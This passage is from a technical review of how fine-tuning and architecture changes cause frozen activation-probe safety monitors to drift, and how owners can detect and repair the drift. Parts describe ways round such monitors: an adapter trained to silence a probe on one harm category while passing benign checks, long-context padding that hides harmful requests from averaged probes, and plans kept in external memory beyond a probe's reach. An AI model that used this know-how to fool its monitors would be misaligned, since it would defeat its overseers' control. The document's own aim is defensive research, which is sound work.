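|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 10 | 4.6 | about 6 |
| Safety (HH-harmless) | 14 | 6.7 | 6.1 |

On all three datasets, the damage was greatest after 25 training steps, although Shire and Kim had predicted that it would not decrease with more steps. The average benign activation was also furthest from its starting point after 25 steps. After 100 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, it was less than half as far away. The first steps apparently caused a large movement that later training partly reversed. Each series used a single random seed, and some HH-harmless training conversations contained prompts from the evaluation, so the exact factors may not be reliable. Still, the number of training steps looks like a poor guide to how far a monitor has drifted.

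The kind of training stage seems more informative. In Shire and Kim's tests of OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning of the base model multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, preference training then multiplied it by 1.05, and reinforcement learning by 1.06. For Tulu 3, the two later stages multiplied it by 0.78 and 0.91. These factors can't be multiplied together to show how one monitor would do across all the stages, because Shire and Kim trained a new probe and set a new threshold at the start of each one. *Fighting the Drift*, the parallel study, did carry frozen probes through all three stages, in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and traced most of the gap between frozen and retrained probes to the supervised stage.

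Maruyama and Pace found a similar pattern in an exploratory study of 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they computed the direction from safe to harmful prompts in the model's activations. The direction changed smoothly within a training stage but jumped markedly between stages, and the jump from the base model to supervised fine-tuning was among the clearest. Directions for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and fraud, changed almost together, so most of the movement probably came from a general reorganisation of the activations. Some of the other jumps may only reflect gaps between the sampled checkpoints.

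Drift accumulates steadily during some long training runs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed an OLMo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Their probe read the model's activations to find which item a prompt had paired with a given name, and was not designed to detect harm. The accuracy of a probe trained at the start and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, dropping at every checkpoint they sampled. The accuracy of probes retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

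About half of the frozen probe's loss therefore remained after retraining, which suggests that the pairing had become harder to read from the activations with any linear probe. The other half came from the frozen probe no longer matching the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the comparison doesn't separate rotation from a loss of information. The steady decline contrasts with Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, where reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning barely affected the probes. One possible reason is that this model had no supervised stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

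Reinforcement learning may sometimes do far worse damage. *The Probe Went Silent*, by the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026), reports that in a study by the research group FAR.AI, the AUROC of deception probes fell from 0.991 to 0.376 during ordinary training on code. This would mean that the probes had begun to rank honest text above deceptive text.

A second round of training can also undo part of the damage from the first. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, 2026) trained models on invented documents to give them an unusual behaviour, then trained them to conceal it. They tested whether probes from the original models could distinguish statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. The table gives averages over four behaviours.

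| Model | Original AUROC | After the documents | After concealment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On Qwen, the probes regained about half of what they had lost, while on Llama they lost a little each time. Part of the fall on Qwen occurred because training on the documents had changed the model's beliefs. It now gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The probes' performance also depended on how developers applied the update. When Nutter and colleagues trained the adapter on Qwen's base model and then added it to the chat model, the probes had an AUROC of 0.75 after the first round and 0.83 after the second.

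### How many updates a threshold survives

If small shifts accumulate, a monitor's lifetime depends strongly on whether they are in the same direction. In an invented example, a monitor has normally distributed benign scores and a 1% false-positive rate. Each update moves all the scores by the same distance and leaves their spread unchanged.

If every shift is upwards, the number of updates before failure is the distance to the limit divided by the size of one shift, rounded up. If each shift is equally likely to go up or down, the scores follow a random walk. If it takes *a* upward shifts in a row to reach the upper limit and *b* downward shifts in a row to reach the lower one, the walk reaches one of them after an average of *a* × *b* updates. With shifts of 0.1 standard deviations, three upward shifts are enough to double the false-positive rate and three downward shifts are enough to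 halve it, so reaching either limit takes nine updates on average.

| Shift per update, in standard deviations | Always upwards: updates until the rate doubles | Random direction: average until it doubles or halves | Always upwards: updates until the rate is 10 times as high | Random direction: average until it changes tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 30 | 21 | 336 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 88 |
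| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

When shifts are random, the number of updates before a monitor reaches the doubling or halving limit varies widely around the average. With shifts of 0.1, a quarter of monitors would reach it after only three updates, because all three shifts would go in the same direction.

Converting Shire and Kim's measured changes into the same units roughly shows which rows are realistic. The later post-training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu 3 correspond to shifts of about 0.02 to 0.09 standard deviations. The two updates from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 correspond to 0.3 and 0.5, supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2 to 0.8, and the first chat training of Mistral-7B to 1.0 or more. A frozen threshold could therefore keep working through several minor updates but could fail after a single major one.

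On this evidence, an operator can't count on successive shifts to cancel out, or use the direction of the last one to predict the next. Repeated safety training might push a monitor's scores the same way each time, since both safety datasets in the fine-tuning series moved benign prompts towards the harmful side of the probe, and the false-positive rate rose in all nine cases of the first group. But the second chat version of Mistral-7B lowered the scores by almost as much as the first had raised them, and both steps for Tulu 3 lowered them.

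## Component changes that alter what a monitor is attached to

A weight update leaves a probe attached to the same place in the model. A component change can remove that place or alter what passes through it, with three possible outcomes:

- The probe cannot run. Google's Gemma 3 has a residual stream of a different width from Gemma 2's, so a Gemma 2 probe has the wrong number of weights. Shire and Kim left this update out of their tests for that reason.
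- The probe runs but reads a quantity with a new meaning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four residual streams of 4,096 numbers each. A probe from a single-stream model of the same width would produce a score for any of the four, but one stream holds only part of what the model has computed about a token.
- The probe runs and works. Phi-3.5-mini has new scaling factors in its position encoding, yet a probe from Phi-3-mini had an AUROC of 0.977 on it, down from 0.978.

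No published experiment appears to have replaced one part of a trained model and then re-tested a frozen probe. Duan and Tsatsos studied only updates that left the architecture unchanged. Shire and Kim came closer, because seven of their 18 numbered pairs of models differed in a design setting, such as the position encoding, the attention window or the vocabulary. But the weights also differed in each of these pairs, so the effect of the setting alone is unknown.

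Testing a frozen probe before and after a component swap looks feasible. *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (2026) replaces the attention in selected layers of a trained transformer with a recurrent or state-space module and keeps the rest of each layer's interface. The new module is trained to reproduce the old attention's output, so the readings of a frozen probe placed after it would drift only to the extent that the two outputs differ. If the developers also retrained the rest of the model, they would need a control, such as a copy of the original given the same extra training without the swap.

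Until someone runs such a test, the evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from models that had the new part from the start.

### Several residual streams

In an ordinary transformer, a token's residual stream contains everything the next layer can use about that token, apart from what attention brings in from other tokens. A probe on the stream therefore has access to the same information. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several, and each layer reads its own weighted blend of them, so a developer has to decide whether a probe should read one stream, their average, the blend that enters a layer, or all the streams side by side.

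The average is the closest equivalent of the old residual stream. In DeepSeek's version, mixing the streams leaves their total unchanged, so the earlier update rule gives

new average = old average + c × (the layer's output),

where c is the average of the weights that distribute the output across the streams. The average starts as the token's embedding and grows by addition, as a single stream does. However, averaging can cancel information. If one stream has a value of 3 along a probe's direction and another has −3, they add nothing to the average, while a layer that reads mainly the first stream receives a strong signal.

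*Ablate and Rescue* tested how much the streams differ in a model with 781 million parameters and four streams, numbered 0 to 3. The researchers set two streams to zero at one layer and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They then restored one of the two and measured how much of that change disappeared. The table gives averages over layers.

| Streams set to zero | Damage undone by restoring the first | Damage undone by restoring the second |
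|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Stream 1 was less useful to restore than the other stream in every pair that included it. Streams 1 and 3 hold fairly similar representations, yet restoring stream 3 undid 16 percentage points more of the damage. Similarity between streams is therefore a poor guide to which one a monitor should read. However, the test measured effects on the next token, and a stream with little influence there could still carry information about harm.

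DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a much larger example, with 284 billion parameters. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated an effective number of streams for each of its 86 sites, which are the attention and feed-forward steps of its 43 layers. The formula is 1/(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²), where each p is one stream's share of the reading or writing weight. Equal shares give 4, while shares of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% give about 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, so a typical site uses about two of the four streams.

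The most-read streams change with depth. Streams 0 and 1 were the most-read streams at 32 of the 44 sites in layers 0 to 21, and streams 2 and 3 were at 36 of the 42 sites in the later layers. A probe on stream 0 might therefore read a heavily used stream at layer 10 and a less used one at layer 30. The most-read and most-written streams also differed at 38% of sites.

The less-used streams still affect accuracy, which fell from 96% to 58% on a set of school maths problems when Zhao and colleagues kept only the two largest writing weights for each token. The streams also differ from one another, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 after the first layer. From layer 22 onwards the model hardly mixes them, so information in one stream mostly stays there unless a layer reads it and writes it elsewhere. This favours probes that read all four streams, at least in the second half of the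 model. Such a probe would need 16,384 weights instead of 4,096, so it would have to be newly trained.

Smaller models may be easier to monitor. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied models with 120 million and 360 million parameters. They found that the signal and the interpretable features gathered in one dominant stream, which made the models behave much like single-stream ones. Initializing the streams differently weakened this dominance, so it depends on training choices as well as size. Developers therefore can't assume that a probe placement that works in one model will suit the next.

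Tools that identify a model's parts by their attention patterns can also fail. A previous-token head is an attention head that looks mainly at the token just before the current one, and researchers usually find it by that pattern. In an informal comparison of models with about 780 million parameters, this method failed in the model with DeepSeek's hyper-connections, where these heads looked more like heads that send most of their attention to a few fixed tokens. Only switching heads off or tracing their effects revealed which ones played the previous-token role. Induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, kept their usual pattern. The hyper-connection model also settled on its predictions earlier, reaching 90% of its final accuracy by layer 22 instead of layer 31, so the best layer for a probe might change too.

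Adding streams to a trained model could disrupt a probe less than training a new model with them from scratch. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) adds the streams during fine-tuning and describes neutral settings: each layer reads the plain average of the streams, the streams do not mix, and each stream receives the layer's full output. If all the streams start as copies of the embedding, these settings keep every stream identical to the old residual stream, so a frozen probe on any of them would give exactly the same score as before. Further training would then make the streams differ, and the paper suggests that forced mixing may disrupt what the model has already learned.

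### State-space and hybrid models

At each token, a state-space model such as Mamba updates its state, a summary of the earlier text, then uses the state to compute an output, which it passes on. A probe could read either the state or the output, and whether the probe works can depend on which one it reads.

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, trained small non-linear probes on a 130-million-parameter Mamba model to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. When given the final state, the probe labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, although 322 were not. When given the average of the token outputs, its predictions were weak but well above chance, with a correlation of 0.25 with the true labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

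Wagh and Singh attribute the poor results from probing the state to its geometry. The states for any two sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. This can't be the whole explanation, because they measured the same similarity among token outputs taken at the end of each 32-token block, and probes on those outputs worked. The final state also gave 79% accuracy on a sentiment test, compared with 84% for the averaged outputs. They had averaged over the 16 values that the state holds for each channel, which may have removed useful information. It is safer to conclude only that a developer should start with the token outputs, since the state may still contain information a probe could use.

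In hybrid models, all layers add their outputs to the same residual stream, so a residual-stream probe still has a place to attach, but tools that read attention weights have none, at least in the replaced layers. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had to derive an attention-like matrix from Mamba's state-space calculations before they could select activations to amplify. Amplifying those activations improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, so the rebuilt tool identified activations that affect behaviour, though the researchers did not test it as a monitor.

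Other methods needed less rebuilding. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports that researchers have adapted steering vectors and tuned lenses to Mamba and similar models with varying success. Steering vectors change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, and tuned lenses translate a middle layer's activations into a guess at the next token.

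The features inside the two kinds of model may also be similar. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba and on Pythia, a transformer, and found that nearly all the features aligned, except mainly those for document structure and formatting. However, Pythia's dictionary was larger, which gave each Mamba feature more candidates to match and may have inflated the result. If the features do align, a developer who trains a new probe can expect to find much the same concepts. A frozen probe would still not transfer between the models, even with perfect alignment, because the same feature can lie along a different direction in each.

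Smaller changes to attention can also affect tools that depend on individual heads. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), intervening on the most influential head flipped 43% to 63% of answers in models with classic multi-head attention, but only 20% in models with grouped-query attention. A monitor built around one important head might have no equivalent head to read in the newer design.

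### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer adds its output to the residual stream in the same form as a dense layer does, so a residual-stream probe runs as before. But a monitor that reads particular neurons in the feed-forward network has to be rebuilt, because those neurons now belong to separate experts and most of them are inactive for any given token.

Routing also lets small changes have sudden effects. Suppose a router gives one expert a score of 0.51 and another 0.50, and only the higher one runs. An update that moves either score by 0.02 could change which expert runs. If the first expert's output adds 0.8 to a probe's score and the second's subtracts 0.4, the switch lowers the probe's score at that token by 1.2, however small the update was. Averaging over hundreds of tokens would hide most such jumps, but a probe that reads only the last token would show any jump there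 in full. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens to a frozen probe.

Barez and colleagues describe a related difficulty for activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another to see what effect it has. In a mixture-of-experts model, the copied activation may change which experts run in later layers, so researchers can't easily separate the direct effect of the activation from the effect of the change in experts.

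### New tokenisers

A new tokeniser requires a new embedding table, which changes the residual stream from its first term onwards. How much a probe's output changes also depends on how it combines tokens.

If a new tokeniser splits the same text into 30% more tokens, a moving average over a fixed number of tokens covers less text. A rule that raises an alarm when any token scores high also has 30% more chances to trigger, which would raise a false-positive rate of 1% to about 1.3% if the tokens were independent. An average over all the tokens is steadier, but it gives more weight to the passages that the new tokeniser splits most finely.

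These effects look small compared with the effects of the retraining that a new embedding table requires. The available test case is mild because the vocabulary grew only from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens between versions 0.2 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Shire and Kim decided in advance to report that pair separately from their main results because of the new tokeniser. A separate text classifier avoids the problem because it receives plain text and applies its own tokeniser.

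### Longer context windows

When a developer extends a model's context window, users can send inputs that may be longer than any the model's monitors were trained on. A monitor can then fail on those inputs even if its scores on short prompts do not change.

In their cyberattack tests on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short inputs. They made long attacks by placing harmful requests before, after or within large amounts of computer code. They used ordinary coding requests in the same way to make long benign prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

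| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Probe with 20 heads, highest token for each | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
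| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a text classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

If 200 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as with no attack, so a probe that averages scores can miss the attack. Using the highest score instead can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a misleading token. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments uses the highest average within any ten-token window, which kept both errors low without long training inputs. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

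Text classifiers can also do worse on long attacks. Flash-Lite missed five times as large a share of long attacks as of short ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6.1% of the long attacks.

### Will linear probes survive new architectures?

Some AI safety researchers argue that interpretability depends on fixity of structure, the assumption that AI systems will stay similar enough for today's tools to remain relevant. Past architecture changes give this argument some support. Tools for recurrent networks did not cover the way transformers move information between tokens. Researchers also had to modify their transformer tools to use them on Mamba, even though Mamba's calculations are mathematically equivalent to a form of attention. Tools should be even harder to adapt to a design with no known equivalence.

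On this view, larger breaks in monitoring tools are likely. AI systems may design architectures that people barely understand, and might eventually modify themselves faster than researchers can rebuild the tools. Competition rewards developers for making models capable rather than easy to understand. An agent could also store its plans in an external memory, where a probe trained to detect planning in the model's activations would not find them.

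The strongest reply is that linear probes depend on linear readouts, which are not specific to transformers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) starts from the fact that parts of a transformer pass information on through linear operations. The output layer, for example, scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation by a fixed matrix. If such a readout has to recover a property, such as whether a text is about France, from the activation x in every context, there must be a fixed vector w for which w·x takes the same value whenever the property does. The activations for "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" can then differ only at right angles to w, so a linear probe that uses w will work on both. The same constraint would apply to any architecture with linear readouts, whatever happens between them.

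Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and replaced its linear output layer with a non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the model learned a circular arrangement of the numbers, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs. A model with a non-linear output layer can therefore learn representations that a linear probe can read, but it does not have to.

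The argument applies only to properties that a linear operation in the model already recovers. This condition is part of the theorem's definition, so the theorem can't establish that harmfulness or deception is such a property. Saurez and colleagues also note that it may not cover information that passes through non-linear gating, such as the matching of queries and keys in attention. Their experiments with existing language models used only transformers, and the results for the smallest, GPT-2 Small, were weak. It sorted descriptions into six animal classes with 25% to 27% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing.

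Newer designs meet the assumptions to different degrees. Hyper-connections replace the single additive stream with streams mixed using weights that vary from token to token, so one fixed w might not be enough. This variation seems to matter little in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the mixing weights in layers 0 to 21 at their averages, the model's text prediction worsened by only 0.2%. Mamba also reads its state with weights that depend on the current token, so the guarantee doesn't cover a probe on the state, though it still covers a probe on a residual stream with a linear output layer.

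The more serious limit for a frozen probe is that the theorem applies to one model at a time. A successor may satisfy every assumption and still use a different w. The reply therefore gives good reason to expect that developers can train new linear probes after most of the component changes of recent years, but no reason to expect the old probes to keep working. It also does not address the agent with an external memory, where a monitor would have to read the stored text.

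## Detecting that a monitor has gone stale

Results from past updates give a model's owner a rough idea of which monitors are at risk before anyone tests the updated model. Once the new model is available, the owner can run each monitor on stored benign prompts to check whether its false-positive rate has changed, and on labelled harmful prompts to check whether it still catches what it should.

### Ranking monitors before the update is tested

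Duan trained a predictor to estimate how much AUROC a frozen probe will lose, using only information available before the probe reads the updated model:

- the model, the layer, the property the probe detects, and the type and purpose of the update
- the probe's performance on the original model, including its AUROC and the share of harmful prompts it catches at strict thresholds
- geometric measures, such as the size of the probe's weights and the distance between the average activations of the two classes

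Duan judged the predictor by rank correlation, which is 1 if it puts the losses in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. With only the first group of inputs, which describe the kind of update planned and what the probe detects, the predictor reached 0.67. Adding the other inputs raised this only to 0.70.

A simple lookup table can use much of the same information. Its prediction for a new case is the average loss in past cases of the same kind, such as privacy probes at layer 12 after safety fine-tuning. Duan compared the best learned predictor with the best of eight such tables in four tests, each time holding out one group of cases and training on the rest. Duan had decided in advance that the predictor should lead by at least 0.05 in two or more tests.

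| Held out in turn | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 12 updates | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Each of 4 properties | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Each of 6 update families | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Each of 2 models | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The predictor's lead over a lookup table was largest for an unseen family of updates, such as QLoRA. The table has no entries for that family, so it uses averages over other kinds of update, while the predictor can still use the update's purpose and the probe's geometry. But two of the six families, LoRA and merged LoRA, damaged almost exactly the same probes. When Duan held out one of them, the other stayed in the training data, which probably made the test easier for the predictor.

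For an unseen model, the predictor missed the 0.05 margin. The lookup table did well because it still had an entry for the same update, layer and property in the other model. The predictor was trained on data from only one model, so it could not learn which differences between models matter. An operator with a new model is in the same position and can expect little more from the predictor than from a table of past results.

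Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which monitors to test first, not which ones to trust. If an operator can re-test only 30% of the monitors, testing them in the order it ranks them finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than using a lookup table or choosing at random. The predictor estimates only the loss of AUROC, so it gives no warning of threshold failures like those Shire and Kim measured.

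### Estimating the new false-positive rate

After an update, an owner can run the same stored prompts through the old and new models and compare how often the monitor raises an alarm. Any difference must come from the model, whereas the alarm rate on live traffic also changes when users change what they ask.

Shire and Kim propose a check that needs only the benign prompts the owner originally used to set the threshold. Let T be the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ the mean and standard deviation of those prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the values afterwards. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the false-positive rate changes by a factor of

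[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The check raises a flag if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the benign scores had a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is then 3.5/1.5 = 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.98%. After an update, the mean is −2.4 and the standard deviation is 1.8. The threshold is then 2.9/1.8 = 1.61 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated rate is 5.4%. This is about 5.5 times the original rate, so the check raises a flag.

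The formula uses the same two quantities as the two-moment model, but that model explained the change on the same prompts whose scores it used. For this check, Shire and Kim calculated the ratio from one set of benign prompts and tested whether it identified failures on another, using 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from their first group of tests. On average across splits of the prompts, about 103 combinations were damaged, meaning that the false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. The table compares the check with four alternatives.

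| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule (a fall of 0.05 or more, or a value below 0.70) | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | More than 89.8% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damage because most of the updates shifted or stretched the scores without reordering them much. It also needs more information than the other checks, since computing AUROC takes labelled harmful prompts as well as benign ones.

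The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the opposite weakness, in that it flags many real changes that are too small to matter to the operator. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of benign scores before and after the update, so it responds to a change anywhere in them. With 1,000 prompts on each side and the usual 5% significance level, it can detect a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations in normally distributed scores. That shift raises a 1% false-positive rate to only 1.5%, and doubling the rate would take a shift of 0.27 standard deviations.

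Average thresholded confidence estimates a classifier's accuracy from how confident the classifier is on unlabelled inputs. It missed half the damage at the cutoff Shire and Kim used, but it ranked the cases slightly better than their own check did, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.952. With a better cutoff, it might work as well as their check.

Counting the stored prompts above the threshold was about as accurate as the formula. The count is noisy because it depends on few prompts. The formula uses all 1,000 scores but can be wrong if they don't follow a normal distribution. With either method, some errors are unavoidable when the true ratio is close to the cutoff, since 1.9 counts as undamaged and 2.1 as damaged.

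Large failures are easier to catch. The check flagged every damaged layer after Mistral-7B's chat training, where the false-positive rate had risen most. After Qwen2.5-7B's chat training, it flagged an average of only 1.0 of 3.2 damaged layers.

About two thirds of the cases in this test were damaged, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be if most updates were harmless. If only 10 updates in 100 did damage, the estimated-rate check would flag about nine damaging updates and nine harmless ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would flag about ten damaging updates and 41 harmless ones.

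The check may also raise more false alarms on other updates. When Shire and Kim artificially shifted all the scores, the check still found 95% of the damage but cleared only 57% of the undamaged cases. This may be because real benign scores often include more very high values than a normal distribution does. That puts the threshold more standard deviations above the mean, where the formula exaggerates the effect of a small shift.

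In Shire and Kim's fine-tuning runs, the check flagged 96% of the damaged cases and cleared 99% of the undamaged ones. But after they removed evaluation prompts that also appeared in the training data, the share of undamaged cases it cleared in the safety runs fell from 99% to 78%, and they could not identify why. The check's detection rate therefore seems more dependable than its false alarm rate.

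An owner who runs the formula already has the scores needed for the direct count, so using both makes sense. Neither works well if the stored prompts no longer resemble what users send. Safe prompts that sound harmful are worth counting separately, as the update to Phi-3.5-mini showed.

### Losses that only labelled harmful prompts reveal

Running a monitor on benign prompts doesn't measure how many harmful prompts it now misses. A drop in the false-positive rate is a warning sign, as with the Mistral chat update that halved detection, but detection can also fall while scores on benign prompts stay the same.

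Shire and Kim showed this with an attack on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They assumed an attacker who controls the update and knows the probe, its layer and its threshold. The attacker trains a small adapter to lower the probe's scores on one category of harm, while keeping all other scores and the model's general behaviour close to those of a clean update. Shire and Kim produced 30 attacked models this way, using three categories, two strengths and five random seeds for each combination.

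For one of the three categories, the stronger attack worked in three of five runs. Detection of that category fell by at least 10 percentage points, and resetting the threshold on benign prompts didn't restore it. Neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check detected the drop. The estimated-rate check uses only benign scores, which had barely changed. AUROC is calculated over all the harmful prompts together, so a drop in one category has less effect on it. If a category makes up a tenth of harmful prompts and its detection rate falls from 70% to 40%, the overall detection rate drops by only 3 points.

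The remedy was a canary check, which used a private set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts for each category and raised a flag if detection fell too far in any category. At the stronger setting, eight attacked models had lost at least 10 points even after a threshold reset. The canary check flagged all eight, including the three that the other checks had missed.

This result is encouraging but preliminary. Shire and Kim designed the canary check after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to evade it. The check gave no false alarms on 603 comparisons with clean updates, but only because they had set its alarm level to ensure this. It estimated the size of the loss to within a factor of 1.5 in only five of nine cases. The sets are small, and with 47 prompts a detection rate of 70% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The check also can't protect a category that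 has no canary prompts.

Ordinary updates may rarely damage a single category like this, since Maruyama and Pace found that the directions for seven kinds of harm moved almost together during training. Re-scoring labelled harmful prompts still takes little extra work, because most owners already have them from building the monitor. Whether a request for a weapon recipe is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so the old labels remain valid. Monitors that detect something the model does, such as lying, are harder to re-test, because the new model may answer differently and its answers then need new labels.

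### What the EU AI Act requires

Duan recommends re-testing monitors after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantisation. Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false-positive rate after every update. The European Union's AI Act has no similarly simple rule for when to test.

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. Providers must show that these systems meet the Act's requirements through a process called conformity assessment. Article 43, as reproduced by SpringLex, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), currently defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance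 with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change this rule. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment and by 12 months for regulated products. These duties will apply from December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

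The definition of a substantial modification refers to the whole AI system, so it can cover a monitor built into the system. The requirements include human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and a model update that disabled a safety monitor could affect all three. An update counts as a substantial modification because of its effect on compliance, so an owner who doesn't re-test the monitor may never learn that the update counted.

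Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives a hypothetical example that closely resembles a frozen monitor. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to warn staff if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The warning system sets its alarm threshold from the first system's risk estimates. The first system's vendor then releases a planned update that improves those estimates for elderly patients. The warning system may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it, and probably neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, also note that many changes to a model are allowed without a new assessment but still alter how far users should rely on its output.

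The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June. He suggests that the guidelines list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including fine-tuning, architectural modifications, replaced guardrails and new safety thresholds. Such a list would cover both model updates and deliberate changes to monitors. Awkwardly, it could also count resetting a drifted threshold as a listed change, but not leaving the threshold alone. Providers can reduce this problem by describing in the first assessment the model updates they expect, and the tests and threshold resets that will follow each one.

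The rule is less clear about component changes. Recital 128 of the Act, which explains the rule, gives a change of "software architecture" as an example of a substantial modification, but does not specify whether a new attention mechanism in a model would count.

Many of the monitors that developers have described guard general-purpose chatbots, which are not usually high-risk systems, so the substantial-modification rule doesn't cover them. The Act also doesn't define when a modified general-purpose model becomes a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that Commission guidelines fill this gap with a threshold based on computing power. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for a new model if the modification uses about a third as much computation as the original training did. That threshold is far too high for deciding when to re-test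 monitors, since 25 steps of safety fine-tuning on about 400 examples pushed Shire and Kim's frozen probe far off its target.

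## Repairing a probe or carrying it to another model

Updating a model can change a probe's false-positive rate, make the probe worse at ranking harmful prompts above benign ones, or both. Setting a new threshold is the easiest repair, but it fixes only the false-positive rate. Other repairs correct the activations before the probe reads them or retrain the probe. If the new model has a different width, the old probe can't run on it, and the probe's owner needs a way to translate between the two models' activations.

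### Re-setting the threshold

To reset a threshold, the owner runs stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the frozen probe and sorts the scores. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false-positive target, the new threshold is about the tenth-highest score. The owner needs no new labels, because the prompts are already known to be benign, but must have kept the prompts themselves, because scores from the old model can't be used to set the new threshold.

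In all nine cases in Shire and Kim's first group, re-setting brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Re-setting with fresh benign prompts from the same source worked about as well.

A new threshold corrects for any shift or overall scaling of the scores, but it doesn't always restore the old detection rate. After Mistral-7B's chat training, detection on the Aegis dataset fell from 40% to 35%, even with a new threshold. In the cases that didn't involve Mistral, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

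The benign prompts used to reset the threshold have to resemble those used to set the original one. *The Base Case* found that prompts from another population left the false-alarm rate off target. An owner without stored prompts could instead choose the threshold that flags the same share of live traffic as before. In Shire and Kim's tests, this worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, harmful prompts took up most of the fixed share of traffic that could be flagged, so the threshold ended up far too high and the monitor caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

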